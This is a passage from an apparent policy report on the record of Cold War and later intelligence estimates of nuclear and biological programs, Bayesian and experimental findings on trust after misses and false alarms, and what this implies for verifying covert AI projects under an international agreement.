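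The agencies' record improved sharply. In 1957 and 1958 they were right in 21 of 43 judgments, fewer than the 25 they would have gotten right by always answering that the country would not seek weapons. From 1960 to 1966 they were right in 135 of 156. Miller's online appendix gives separate percentages for the two possible answers, and converting them into counts shows which errors the agencies stopped making.

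| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Country did seek weapons: agencies predicted it | 14 of 18 (78%) | 43 of 56 (77%) |
| Country did not seek weapons: agencies wrongly predicted that it would | 18 of 25 (72%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Predictions that a country would seek weapons: correct | 14 of 32 (44%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Predictions that a country would not: correct | 7 of 11 (64%) | 92 of 105 (88%) |

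The agencies almost stopped raising false alarms, but they were no better at identifying the countries that would seek a bomb. They cut false alarms without missing more of these countries, which suggests that they had better evidence or reasoned better from it.

Miller attributes the improvement in accuracy to learning from mistakes. In 1960 the CIA wrote a "validity study" of the 1958 estimate. Accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points for countries the agencies had marked as intelligence targets in 1958, after Miller controlled for other differences, and by only 14 points for the rest. He also checked several other explanations. Accuracy had risen by 1960, before President Kennedy, who cared more than Eisenhower about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, took office. The membership of the board that supervised the estimates changed little between 1958 and 1960, while accuracy rose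 from 56 to 92 percent. The Corona satellites were pointed mainly at China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea, but accuracy improved most for Japan and Western Europe. The agencies also did not raise their score by becoming vaguer. Miller separately scored an estimate from 1974, which was 89 percent correct.

But most of the improvement concerned friendly and fairly open countries. In the 1950s the agencies had at least twice wrongly expected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany to seek the bomb. Israel was hiding a real weapons program, and judgments about it became less accurate after 1958. In January 1961 a committee of the US agencies wrote a post-mortem on their failure to detect the Israeli program in time. If a similar pattern held for AI, a government could learn to stop suspecting allies without getting better at finding a determined rival's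 secret project.

### Bollfrass on American, British and German estimates

The political scientist Alexander Bollfrass, who wrote *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, reached a more favorable result from a wider set of Cold War estimates. In a summary for the political science site Good Authority, he reports that American and British estimates of foreign nuclear programs were correct "well over 90 percent of the time," while continental European services were wrong half the time. He compared the American and British records with those of West and East Germany. Since the 1960s, the services had underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they exaggerated it. Bollfrass treats the overestimate of Iraq as a major exception.

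His summary gives neither the number of estimates nor the rule for calling one correct, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference from Miller's figure comes from the scoring. It does report that analysts did worse on large, complex programs, especially those that generated electricity, and on programs that relied on imports. British and American intelligence, for example, underestimated Pakistan's progress even though they watched the engineer A. Q. Khan early in his career as an importer of nuclear equipment. The Belfer Center's *The Half-Lives of Others*, another summary of Bollfrass's research, reports that countries that debated their nuclear options openly were also hard to assess.

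Inspections helped intelligence services, which tended to make better estimates where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied stricter rules. Bollfrass argues that inspectors make secret weapons work harder to conceal even when they only check the accounts at declared sites. Analysts also use inspectors' reports directly. In his study of India and Argentina, British analysts followed IAEA information on individual Indian plants, and American analysts considered whether the agency's inventory controls and surveillance equipment at an Argentine reactor were adequate.

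For that study Bollfrass included only complete assessments that a government body had written for senior officials, which excluded most routine reporting. He compared each one with what historians now know. Clear overestimates were a minority, but estimates of the same country could be too high at one time and too low at another. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, the US agencies gave better than even odds that India would decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years, and thought it could have about a dozen by 1970. India had no such arsenal for another two decades. The United States then paid less attention to India, and the agencies gave no warning of the Indian explosion of 1974. Afterwards they overestimated how much India wanted weapons, which Bollfrass believes was partly to make up for having been surprised.

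India's promises were less useful to analysts than the inspectors' reports. American, British and West German analysts assumed that India would not use safeguarded foreign technology for an explosion, but India made its 1974 device with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. Indian officials had said openly that they did not think an underground "peaceful" explosion would break their agreements. Monitors of an AI agreement could be misled in the same way if they and the rival understood a permitted use differently.

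### Studies that found exaggeration

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined in a 2014 article why the United States had misjudged foreign nuclear programs. Bollfrass cites it among earlier studies that found a tendency to overestimate, with some underestimates. *Weapons grade*, a 2010 magazine article by Koch, describes an earlier working paper by Montgomery on sixteen states suspected of seeking the bomb, including wartime Germany and 1990s Iraq. The United States had overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery argued that the estimates followed policy, and that warnings about North Korea became more alarming as relations worsened in the early 2000s.

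One of Montgomery's examples shows that such scores can change with new evidence. He doubted the American claim that North Korea had a developed program to enrich uranium with centrifuges. In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a hall containing what its engineers said were 2,000 centrifuges. The Americans may still have exaggerated what existed in 2002, but a researcher scoring the claim after Hecker's visit would have been less likely to call it a false alarm.

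Estimates of Soviet weapons allow a finer test because they are numerical. Latham, in *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, compared about 300 American figures for Soviet bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles with counts that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published after the Cold War. He subtracted the Bulletin's count from each American figure, then tested whether the error depended on who was president. He measured each president's views partly by comparing the president's speeches on defense with those of the most liberal and most conservative members of Congress. He used only speeches from before the president had access to secret reports, so that the reports could not have shaped those views.

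Presidents who were one standard deviation more hawkish received estimates about 60 weapons higher in each category. Latham argues that a president cannot easily check a report, so he judges his intelligence chief partly by whether the reports match what he already believes. A chief who wants to keep his job then has a reason to play down evidence that contradicts the president. The temptation should be greatest where the truth is slow to emerge, and the link with hawkishness was stronger in forecasts than in counts of current weapons. A five-year forecast of a rival's AI progress would have the same weakness.

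The 300 observations are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only seven presidencies. When Latham used percentage errors instead of raw numbers, the result held for a general measure of conservatism but not for the one based on speeches. When he also controlled for tension between the superpowers, neither measure was statistically significant. He attributes this to the Eisenhower years, which percentages weight heavily because the real Soviet force was small. Those years are also hard to reconcile with his theory. The average error was largest under Eisenhower, but the missile gap embarrassed him, so it is hard to explain the error as analysts telling him what he wanted to hear.

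### Canadian forecasts and underconfidence

The most carefully scored set of forecasts comes from a Canadian government intelligence unit and does not concern weapons programs. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined reports that the unit's Middle East and Africa analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011. In their internal drafts, the analysts gave most forecasts a numerical probability, so nobody had to guess what "likely" meant. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Outside experts then determined what had happened.

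Of 1,514 Canadian forecasts, 94 percent were on the correct side of 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The Canadian forecasts scored 0.074. The American judgments about intelligence targets that Miller examined scored 0.520 in 1957–58, much worse than always answering 50 percent, and 0.065 in the 1960s.

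The Canadian analysts were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found that the forecasts became more accurate when their probabilities were moved closer to 0 or 100 percent, for instance from 75 to 90 percent. Underconfidence was greater on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. The researchers suggest that analysts who must defend their work to managers and skeptical officials learn to avoid overstatement. Their later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), again found good accuracy and too little confidence, this time in 2,013 forecasts expressed in words.

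These results may not apply to other services. Estimators in the United States had the opposite fault, overconfidence, in 1957 and 1958, when only 6 of the 14 events they treated as certain took place. In the 1960s, 29 of 31 did. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) assesses about 2,000 national security officials for overconfidence. A government that knew its own service's habit could adjust for it, for example by reading a Canadian "likely" as nearly certain. But Mandel and Barnes warn against applying their correction to an organization whose forecasts nobody has scored.

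Elections, wars and changes of government are also easier to score than secret weapons programs, because their outcomes usually become public. The 94 percent figure is good evidence that trained analysts can judge political events, but it is of little use for estimating how likely they are to find something a government is hiding.

### Why the results differ

Separating the periods resolves some of the disagreement over whether misses or exaggerations are more common. In Miller's data for 1957–58, false predictions that a country would seek weapons outnumbered failures to predict it by 18 to 4. From 1960 to 1966, failures to predict outnumbered false predictions by 13 to 8. Bollfrass also finds that underestimates predominate from the 1960s on. The two researchers therefore agree on the direction of the change, although Miller's ratio of 13 to 8 is much smaller than Bollfrass's ten to one.

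The two tallies also measure different things. Miller asked whether a country would seek a bomb, while Bollfrass's ten-to-one ratio concerns how far a country had progressed. An estimate can be right on one question and wrong on the other. For example, an analyst who said in 1964 that Indian leaders would eventually decide to build nuclear weapons was right about the country's direction, but wrong if he expected an arsenal by 1970.

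Montgomery's nine out of sixteen is a count of countries, while the other researchers counted individual judgments. If the agencies assessed a country eleven times and exaggerated its program once, Montgomery would count one overestimated country, and the others would count one overestimate in eleven judgments. His sample also included only countries thought to have pursued weapons, which leaves out the many cases where the agencies correctly saw nothing to worry about. Latham averaged the size of errors, so a few huge overestimates from the 1950s can outweigh many small underestimates.

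Vague estimates are also hard to score. Miller left out 54 judgments. Counting them all as wrong would lower the agencies' score from 78 to 62 percent, and counting them all as right would raise it to 83 percent. The Canadian analysts used words too imprecise to convert to a number in about 16 percent of their forecasts. When Mandel and Barnes treated each of these as a 50 percent forecast, the Brier score worsened only slightly, from 0.074 to 0.097. Bollfrass describes West German reports on India that contained so little analysis that they could hardly be wrong.

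Tallies that leave out vague statements probably miss some exaggeration, because officials still read those statements. The impression an estimate leaves is also much harder to score than its wording. Bollfrass notes that repeated discussion of what a country could do with its nuclear plants may have alarmed policymakers more than any single judgment justified. The estimate behind the missile gap caused similar alarm when readers took the number of missiles the Soviet Union "could" produce as a prediction.

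### Programs that nobody found

All these scores depend on what later became known. If a state ran a secret program and no outsider ever learned of it, researchers will count an estimate that found no program as correct. The known misses came to light through events such as Iraq's defeat in a war, which forced it to admit inspectors, and the defection of two senior Soviet scientists.

From 1978, Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant near the town of Pilcaniyeu, and only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. British analysts wrote in 1979 and 1980 that Argentina had no current weapons program but wanted to keep the option open. Bollfrass rates these as accurate accounts of Argentine intentions, although the analysts did not know about the plant. Argentina's president announced it in November 1983. If he had not, and nobody else had exposed the plant,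 there would be no sign that the British had missed anything.

The American record on Pilcaniyeu is still unclear. A 1985 CIA paper claimed that the United States had known of the plant since 1981, but earlier US assessments do not mention it. A former Argentine official recalled that the US embassy's nuclear attaché asked to visit because of satellite images, and that the Argentines camouflaged everything before he came. US agencies may have seen the building without working out what it was for.

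Missed programs that never come to light make a service's detection rate look higher than it is. Suppose rivals run twenty secret programs and a service reports twelve of them. Of the other eight, four come to light years later and four never do. A researcher who knows of sixteen programs would conclude that the service found 75 percent of the rivals' programs, when it really found 60 percent. If two of the twelve correct reports are never confirmed, the researcher may also count them as false alarms, and the service will look more alarmist than it is. The researcher would then credit the service with finding ten of fourteen known programs, or 71 percent, which is still above the true figure.

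The distortion is probably small for nuclear weapons programs, which require large plants and have usually led to a test explosion. It could be larger for biological programs, since a laboratory can destroy its cultures and go back to making vaccines. A covert AI project might be even easier to erase. Its owners could return the chips to permitted work, then delete the trained system or present it as the product of a lawful project.

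Researchers could reduce the problem by looking only at programs revealed without the help of intelligence, such as when archives opened after a government fell, and counting how many the services had already reported. There would be few such cases, and they may be the programs that their owners hid least well. Any detection probability calculated from history, including the 77 percent in Miller's data for the 1960s, is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

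## Theory and experiments: what past errors do to trust in detection

A government has to guess the detection probability and false-alarm rate of its own intelligence services from the cases it remembers, which leave out any misses that never came to light. Probability theory shows how much a remembered error should change its trust in the next report. Experiments suggest that people react differently, and in particular that false alarms can make them doubt all-clears even when no all-clear has ever been wrong.

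### How a report should change a belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. A government starts with a prior, which is the chance it gives to a rival's having a secret program before its service has reported anything. After a warning, the chance that the program exists equals the chance of a correct warning divided by the chance of any warning, correct or false. After an all-clear, it equals the chance of a miss divided by the chance of any all-clear. If p is the prior, d the detection probability and f the false-alarm rate, then:

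- chance of a program after a warning = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]
- chance of a program after an all-clear = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The service in the earlier example detects 90 percent of real programs and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of innocent cases. Twenty of every hundred suspicions are well founded, so the prior is 20 percent. After a warning, the chance of a program is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 82 percent, and after an all-clear it is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.76), or 2.6 percent. The table compares this service with the two scandals and a fourth case, a service that warns on less evidence. All the figures are invented.

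| Service | Detection probability | False-alarm rate | Chance of a program after a warning | Chance of a program after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remembered errors | 90% | 5% | 82% | 2.6% |
| The government remembers a miss | 50% | 5% | 71% | 11.6% |
| The government remembers a false alarm | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3.4% |
| The service asks for less evidence before it warns | 97% | 30% | 45% | 1.1% |

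The government's prior estimate of the chance that the rival has a program matters as much as the quality of the intelligence service. If that estimate were 2 percent, a warning from the service in the top row would raise it to 27 percent, because false alarms would outnumber correct warnings. If it were 80 percent, an all-clear from the same service would lower it to 30 percent. Two governments can therefore read identical reports and reasonably disagree about whether to sign an agreement.

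A government that has lost confidence in its intelligence service can regain some by searching again. Four independent all-clears from a service that detects only half of all programs would leave about a 1.9 percent chance that a program exists, which is lower than the chance left by a single all-clear from the service that detects 90 percent. But repeated searches are rarely independent. If satellites missed a program this year because it is underground, they will probably miss it next year too.

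### How much one error should count

One bad case would rarely justify the drop from 90 to 50 percent in the second row. If the government's belief in 90 percent detection rests on twenty known programs, of which the service found eighteen, one more miss makes the record eighteen of twenty-one, or 86 percent. The service would have to miss sixteen programs in a row before its record fell to 50 percent.

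A single miss can justify a drop that large only if the earlier confidence rested on very little evidence, roughly the equivalent of one known program. That could well be true of covert AI projects. Nobody has a record of twenty hidden AI projects from which to calculate a detection rate, so a government's confidence would come mostly from reasoning about chips and electricity. Discovering one missed project could reasonably reduce that confidence sharply.

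A miss should also count for more if it exposes a method of hiding that would work again. Biopreparat's civilian cover, for example, protected dozens of sites, so Western services' failures at those sites were not independent. A miss should count for less if the next program would be of a different kind. Failing to recognize a germ laboratory is weak evidence about whether a service can find a large data center, which uses far more electricity.

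Even a perfectly rational government would lose trust faster than it gained it. In the example of the twenty programs, finding one more would raise the service's record from 90 to 90.5 percent, while missing one would lower it by more than four percentage points. The better a government thinks its service is, the more a failure lowers that estimate and the less a success raises it.

### Asking for less evidence

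A service that has just missed a program can try to avoid another miss by warning on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study how people and machines tell a signal from noise, describes the trade-off this involves. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, a paper about the US agencies, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) illustrate it with analysts who must tell stable dictatorships from unstable ones. Some evidence clearly points one way, but the two kinds of government often look alike. In those cases analysts will make mistakes however hard anyone presses them, and can choose only which kind to make. Two equally skilled analysts may produce very different records because one would rather raise many false alarms than miss a single collapse, while the other would rather miss some collapses than raise many false alarms.

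The bottom row of the table shows a service that has lowered its threshold for issuing a warning. It detects 97 percent of programs, up from 90, but raises false alarms in 30 percent of innocent cases, up from 5. After an all-clear, the chance of a program is only 1.1 percent, lower than before. Its warnings are right only 45 percent of the time, about as often as those of the service with a remembered false alarm. If the government does not know that the threshold has moved, it will keep treating a warning as 82 percent reliable.

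Whether to lower the threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 200 of 1,000 suspicions were well founded, the original service would miss 20 programs and raise 40 false alarms. The service with the lower threshold would miss 6 and raise 240. Lowering the threshold prevents 14 misses but adds 200 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does more than fourteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

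By the same reasoning, the service should warn whenever the chance of a program exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad, the service should warn at 10 percent. If no miss is tolerable, the threshold falls to zero and the service should warn about everyone. Tetlock and Mellers point out that few politicians want to be caught tolerating any risk of missing, say, a radiological bomb, although taken literally, that position would require accepting unlimited false alarms. They cite an account in which Vice President Dick Cheney treated even a 1 percent chance of overlooking Iraqi weapons as unacceptable.

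Lowering the threshold is also different from getting better at telling real programs from false alarms. New satellites or better-trained analysts could raise the detection probability without adding false alarms. An outsider who sees only that a service has caught a program it would once have missed can't tell whether the service has improved or just lowered its threshold.

### Operators with faulty alarms

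Researchers who study how people use machines have measured trust in warnings separately from trust in all-clears. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, call the corresponding behaviors compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and reliance, the tendency not to act while it stays silent. In theory, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses mainly reliance.

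Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 University of Illinois students, who did two tasks at once. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball from reaching the edge of a box. They also had to read a gauge lower on the screen, which was deliberately hard to read, and press a key when its value left a permitted range. The gauge left its range in half of the 80 scored trials, which lasted 30 seconds each.

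The experimenters divided the students into four groups. One had no help, and another had a computer voice that announced every failure correctly. The other two groups had a voice that was right in only 48 of the 80 trials. For the false-alarm group, it announced all 40 failures but also 32 that had not happened. For the miss group, it never raised a false alarm but announced only 8 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told both of these groups which kind of mistake to expect.

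The false alarms reduced compliance, as the theory predicts. When the voice correctly announced a failure, students in the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid and 0.91 seconds for students with no aid. The miss group took 0.37 seconds, so working with an aid that missed most failures had not slowed their response to the ones it announced.

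The results for reliance were more surprising. In the false-alarm group the voice never missed a failure, so its silence always meant that nothing was wrong. A student following Bayes' rule would have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke. Yet these students controlled the ball worse than students with the perfect aid, even in trials where the voice stayed silent. The researchers conclude that the students were checking the gauge unnecessarily. False alarms had reduced both kinds of trust in the aid, while misses appeared to reduce only one.

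Students in the miss group had good reason to distrust the voice's silence, and this made them vigilant. They caught 95 percent of the failures that the voice missed, but they also reported a failure in about 18 percent of the trials where the voice was silent and the gauge was fine, more than twice the rate of the false-alarm group. Intelligence analysts after 1991 similarly had a justified fear of missing something and were ready to see weapons that were not there.

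The experiment was small, with eight students in each group before the researchers dropped one for unusually poor tracking. Dixon and colleagues offer explanations that have little to do with trust in any deep sense. One is that a voice that speaks in most trials is distracting. Another is that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until much later, so false alarms may leave a stronger impression that the machine is bad. An earlier simulation with pilots had hinted at the same effect on reliance but was too insensitive to establish it. Other experiments do not always produce the same pattern. In at least one, misses also lowered compliance, though less than they lowered reliance. The sturdiest finding seems to be that people who have heard many false alarms become less willing to trust the machine when it is silent.

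If governments behave similarly, the false alarm about Iraq in 2002 could have made them doubt later reports that a country has no secret program. An AI agreement would depend mostly on reports of this kind.

### Why good news restores trust slowly

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, asked 103 college students to rate how strongly each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news affected trust much more than good news did. The good news with the strongest effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had received legal authority to close the plant. Most reassurances about the managers' own conduct had little effect.

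Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, later surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on the nuclear power industry and the food supply, in which people's general trust beforehand also mattered, as well as whether the news was good or bad. The same scandal may therefore affect officials who already respected the intelligence services differently from those who never did.

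People rated hypothetical news, so the ratings show what they expect to feel. The ratings also don't show that people are unreasonable. When a service has a good record, a rational judge should react more strongly to a failure than to another success. A reaction would be unreasonable if it were much larger than the record justified, and the surveys include no record to compare it with.

Intelligence services probably have a harder time earning trust than nuclear plants do. Their successes often stay secret to protect the source, and an accurate all-clear produces no event to report. Slovic attributes much of the loss of trust to the way an open democracy works, amplified by social and technological change. By that reasoning, a democracy that holds public inquiries might trust its services less than an authoritarian rival trusts its own, even if the rival's services are no better. None of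 the surveys tested that comparison.

### Agencies blamed in both directions

Officials and legislators also punish intelligence agencies for their errors, which changes how readily the agencies issue warnings. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong." When critics attack an agency for a miss, it lowers its threshold for warnings. It then issues false alarms, gets a reputation for crying wolf, and raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. Tetlock and Mellers's main example is the decade after 2001, when critics blamed US agencies for failing to connect the evidence before the September 11 attacks, and then for drawing too many connections in the evidence on Iraq. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) sums up the lesson agencies learn as "don't make the last mistake," and notes that shifting priorities in this way may not improve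 long-term accuracy.

The same thing can happen with an organization's routines. After 2001, reformers pressed the agencies to share information, partly through a network called SIPRNet. In 2010 a soldier at a remote post in Iraq copied thousands of confidential documents from that network and gave them to WikiLeaks. The CIA had been criticized for staying off SIPRNet, but after the leak its decision looked wise.

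Part of the explanation is that people judge agencies after they know what happened. People who learn that an attack occurred tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. They also rate a decision by its result, even when the person deciding could not have foreseen it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, repeated a 1988 experiment on this second tendency with 692 participants, up from 20 in the original. Participants again rated decisions with good outcomes more favorably than the same decisions with bad outcomes. So an intelligence service that reasoned well but was unlucky can expect to lose about as much trust as a careless one.

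An agency that expects blame either way has reason to write estimates that nobody can prove wrong. Tetlock and Mellers invent a typical example, a forecast that North Korea will quite likely continue its threats but that the succession raises the possibility of sharp changes "in either a confrontational or conciliatory direction." Almost any outcome would fit this forecast. A government reading such estimates never learns how accurate its agency is, so its trust depends even more on the few failures that became public.

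Tetlock and Mellers propose that analysts give numerical probabilities, that agencies score them over many forecasts, and that political critics enter forecasts under the same rules. Publishing the scores would also separate the factual question of how likely it is that a program exists from the political question of whether misses or false alarms are worse. They admit that politicians may not want this, since some use intelligence as a tool while in office and attack it when out of office. In a companion chapter, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, they warn that holding people accountable does not solve the problem by itself.

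Tetlock and Mellers's theory of alternating blame fits Iraq well, but they offer no measurements of it, and they call their curves illustrating the lost accuracy "purely speculative." Miller's count of American nuclear predictions is evidence against the theory. After the 1950s the agencies almost stopped raising false alarms, yet they did not miss more of the countries that sought a bomb. If they had only raised their threshold for sounding an alarm, they would have missed more. They had also reviewed their old forecasts, which is roughly what Tetlock and Mellers recommend.

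Scoring would help less with covert programs, because analysts learn best when the same kind of problem recurs and they soon find out whether they were right.

### Remembered cases as a guide

People rarely remember detection rates and are more likely to compare a new situation with a past case. The comparison can influence them even when the resemblance is trivial. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) gave 42 political science students an invented international crisis in which one country threatened a smaller one. Some versions included incidental details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in railway boxcars, while others recalled Vietnam, with details such as refugees in small boats. The details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but students who read the Second World War version were more supportive of intervention.

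In two related experiments, Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. Ratings were higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. These participants knew their subject well, so knowledge alone does not protect people from being influenced by such comparisons.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that leaders learn most from what they experienced firsthand, from events early in their adult lives, and from wars or crises with large consequences for their own country. They pay more attention to what happened than to why, so they often apply a lesson where the original causes are absent. Vivid information also holds attention better than statistics do, so a tally of 199 predictions will probably impress people less than the case of Curveball.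 Jervis's account implies that an official who worked on Iraq in 2002 would worry more about false alarms than one who spent the early 1990s learning what inspectors found there, even if both had read the same histories.

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong tested how analogies influenced the American decisions to enter the Vietnam War in 1965. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers repeatedly compared Vietnam with Korea, where American troops had stopped a communist invasion of the south. They also remembered that China had sent its army into Korea when American forces neared its border. Khong argues that the comparison explains why they chose to escalate gradually, since they wanted to save South Vietnam without provoking China. George Ball, a senior State Department official, pointed out important differences between the two countries and thought the French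 defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but he did not persuade his colleagues.

Skeptics reply that leaders decide first and look for an analogy afterwards. Johnson publicly invoked the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler as a reason not to conciliate, and an analogy with Hitler can justify almost any firm policy. In surveys, people's support for military intervention correlates with whether they compare a crisis to the Second World War or to Vietnam, but the surveys do not establish whether the comparison or the opinion came first.

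Khong's best answer is that Johnson's advisers used the analogies in private as well as in public, and that the Korean case fits the particular strategy they chose, while a general wish to fight would have fitted several strategies. His evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, because advisers also try to persuade one another in private. Gilovich's experiment avoids this problem because the students did not choose which details they read. It shows that a reminder can change advice, but not that one changed the advice Johnson received.

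The objection is especially strong for memories of intelligence failure. Jervis observes that policymakers find the weaknesses of intelligence reassuring as well as troubling, because they can follow their own preferences when the reports disagree. An official who opposes an AI treaty can cite the nuclear work agencies missed before 1991, and one who opposes confronting a rival can cite the weapons they imagined in 2002. Neither citation would show that the memory formed the official's opinion. Better evidence would be an official who took a position against his known preference because of such a memory, or officials with the same politics who divided according to which failure they had lived through.

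### From students to governments

Jervis warns against directly applying to governments what researchers learn from how "college sophomores respond in the laboratory," though he would be surprised if intelligence officers reasoned radically differently from everyone else. Few experienced officials take part in experiments because they are busy, wary of being studied and reluctant to reveal how they decide. The limited research suggests that they do differ from students. Gilovich's findings on coaches and sportswriters are some evidence that experts share at least one weakness with students, but a coach rating a player has no staff to challenge his judgment and no rival agency to write a dissent.

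The alarm experiment resembles intelligence work less than their shared terms suggest. The students saw a green or red flash after every trial, so within an hour they had a good idea of how reliable their aid was. A government gets perhaps a handful of confirmed errors in a generation, so a single dramatic case has more influence, which probably makes overreaction worse than in the laboratory. On the other hand, a government has months to consult people who remember the cases that went right, while the students had only seconds.

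A rival, unlike a gauge, can learn which signs an intelligence service looks for and avoid producing them, so a detection probability that held in the last case may not hold in the next. Bayes' rule still applies, but the government has to guess a detection rate that the rival is trying to lower. Publicity about a miss can make this worse by revealing to other states which method of concealment worked.

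The experiments therefore support predictions about the direction of changes in trust better than about their size. It is reasonable to expect people to lose trust faster than they regain it, and sometimes to distrust all-clears because of false alarms. But no one can calculate how much a president's confidence would fall from how much a student's performance fell. None of these experiments asked anyone to judge whether a rival had a secret weapons program or AI project.

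Governments also have different ways of acting on distrust than the students did. A student who doubted the voice could look at the gauge, but doing so let the ball drift. An official who doubts an all-clear about a hidden AI project has no such gauge, but he can press for inspectors, spend more on intelligence collection, or keep his own country's forbidden work going as insurance. If he does that in secret, the rival's intelligence service will have a real program to find.

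## What governments did after their intelligence was wrong

After famous intelligence errors, governments have demanded inspectors, relied on satellites, rejected an agreement and refused to act on warnings. The error may have caused the choice or only supplied an argument for it. The best evidence that it was the cause is that a leader acted against his own inclination, or that a government gave something up to avoid repeating the mistake.

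### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 requires members without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear material to IAEA inspectors. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and the IAEA was inspecting its declared plants while the country secretly worked on enriching uranium. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Department of Energy, explains why the inspectors missed this work. Their agreement with Iraq essentially limited them to certain points in declared plants and gave them little information about anything else. Iraq did some of the secret work in buildings next to the ones they were visiting. Other parts were far from any declared site, and the old inspections would probably never have found them, according to *IAEA safeguards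 additional protocol*, an explainer from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade.

The agency's member states changed the rules in stages. In 1992 they agreed that governments should report the designs of new plants earlier. The agency's staff then spent several years on studies and field trials before drafting the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to each country's inspection agreement, which the governing board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must describe its nuclear industry broadly, including activities that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter every building on a declared nuclear site. They can also ask for access elsewhere when they have a question or find an inconsistency, and can take samples from the surroundings to look for traces of undeclared work. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), a paper from the Brookhaven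 laboratory, describes a new explicit aim of providing assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

The Additional Protocol is the clearest case of a missed weapons program leading to a demand for access, and many states opened their own territory to inspectors in order to get that access. The protocol also had other causes. Rockwood, who was the International Atomic Energy Agency's negotiator, traces its origins in *Model Additional Protocol* to before the discovery in Iraq. Rosenthal and colleagues also credit American pressure, alarm about North Korea, and the fact that Iraq, having just lost a war, could not influence the agency's deliberations. Governments with nuclear industries bargained to limit the burden on themselves. They kept dual-use equipment off the list of items that states must report, and the agency does not systematically verify the exports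 that states do report.

The United States gave up little. As an official nuclear power, it did not have to accept inspections, and it adopted the protocol with an exclusion for national security. It had already volunteered for ordinary inspections because countries such as Germany and Japan feared that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a US government analysis, the offer was critical in persuading them to join the NPT.

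States can also decline the protocol. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 137 states with both agreements in force at the end of 2024 and 47 with only the safeguards agreement. Iran, the country other governments most wanted the agency to clear, applied the protocol for some years without ratifying it. According to an ABC 17 News timeline, it told the agency in February 2021 that it would stop.

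### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol in 1995 to add the inspections their treaty lacked. Under the final draft, each state would declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to a random selection of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. On July 25, 2001, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes. The talks then collapsed, Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

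American officials knew by then about Biopreparat, the nominally civilian network that had hidden much of the Soviet program. At a U.S. House hearing two weeks before the announcement, two witnesses drew opposite lessons from it. Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, said the United States had established the Soviet and Iraqi violations only after years of compiling intelligence. He argued that international inspectors could not collect that kind of information. A militarily useful quantity of germs weighs pounds rather than tons, and a cheating government could clean up a declared site or work at an undeclared one.

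James Leonard, a retired ambassador who had worked on the original convention, thought the protocol would force Russia to reveal what remained of the Soviet program. He conceded that inspectors could not detect cheating with high confidence, but he thought a government that cheated would have to worry about defectors and traces it had failed to remove, and would probably overrate the United States. He said many foreigners believed the country was omniscient, and he was glad for enemies to go on believing it. Saddam Hussein was reportedly convinced that the CIA knew he had disarmed, which gives some support to Leonard's view of how rivals see American intelligence.

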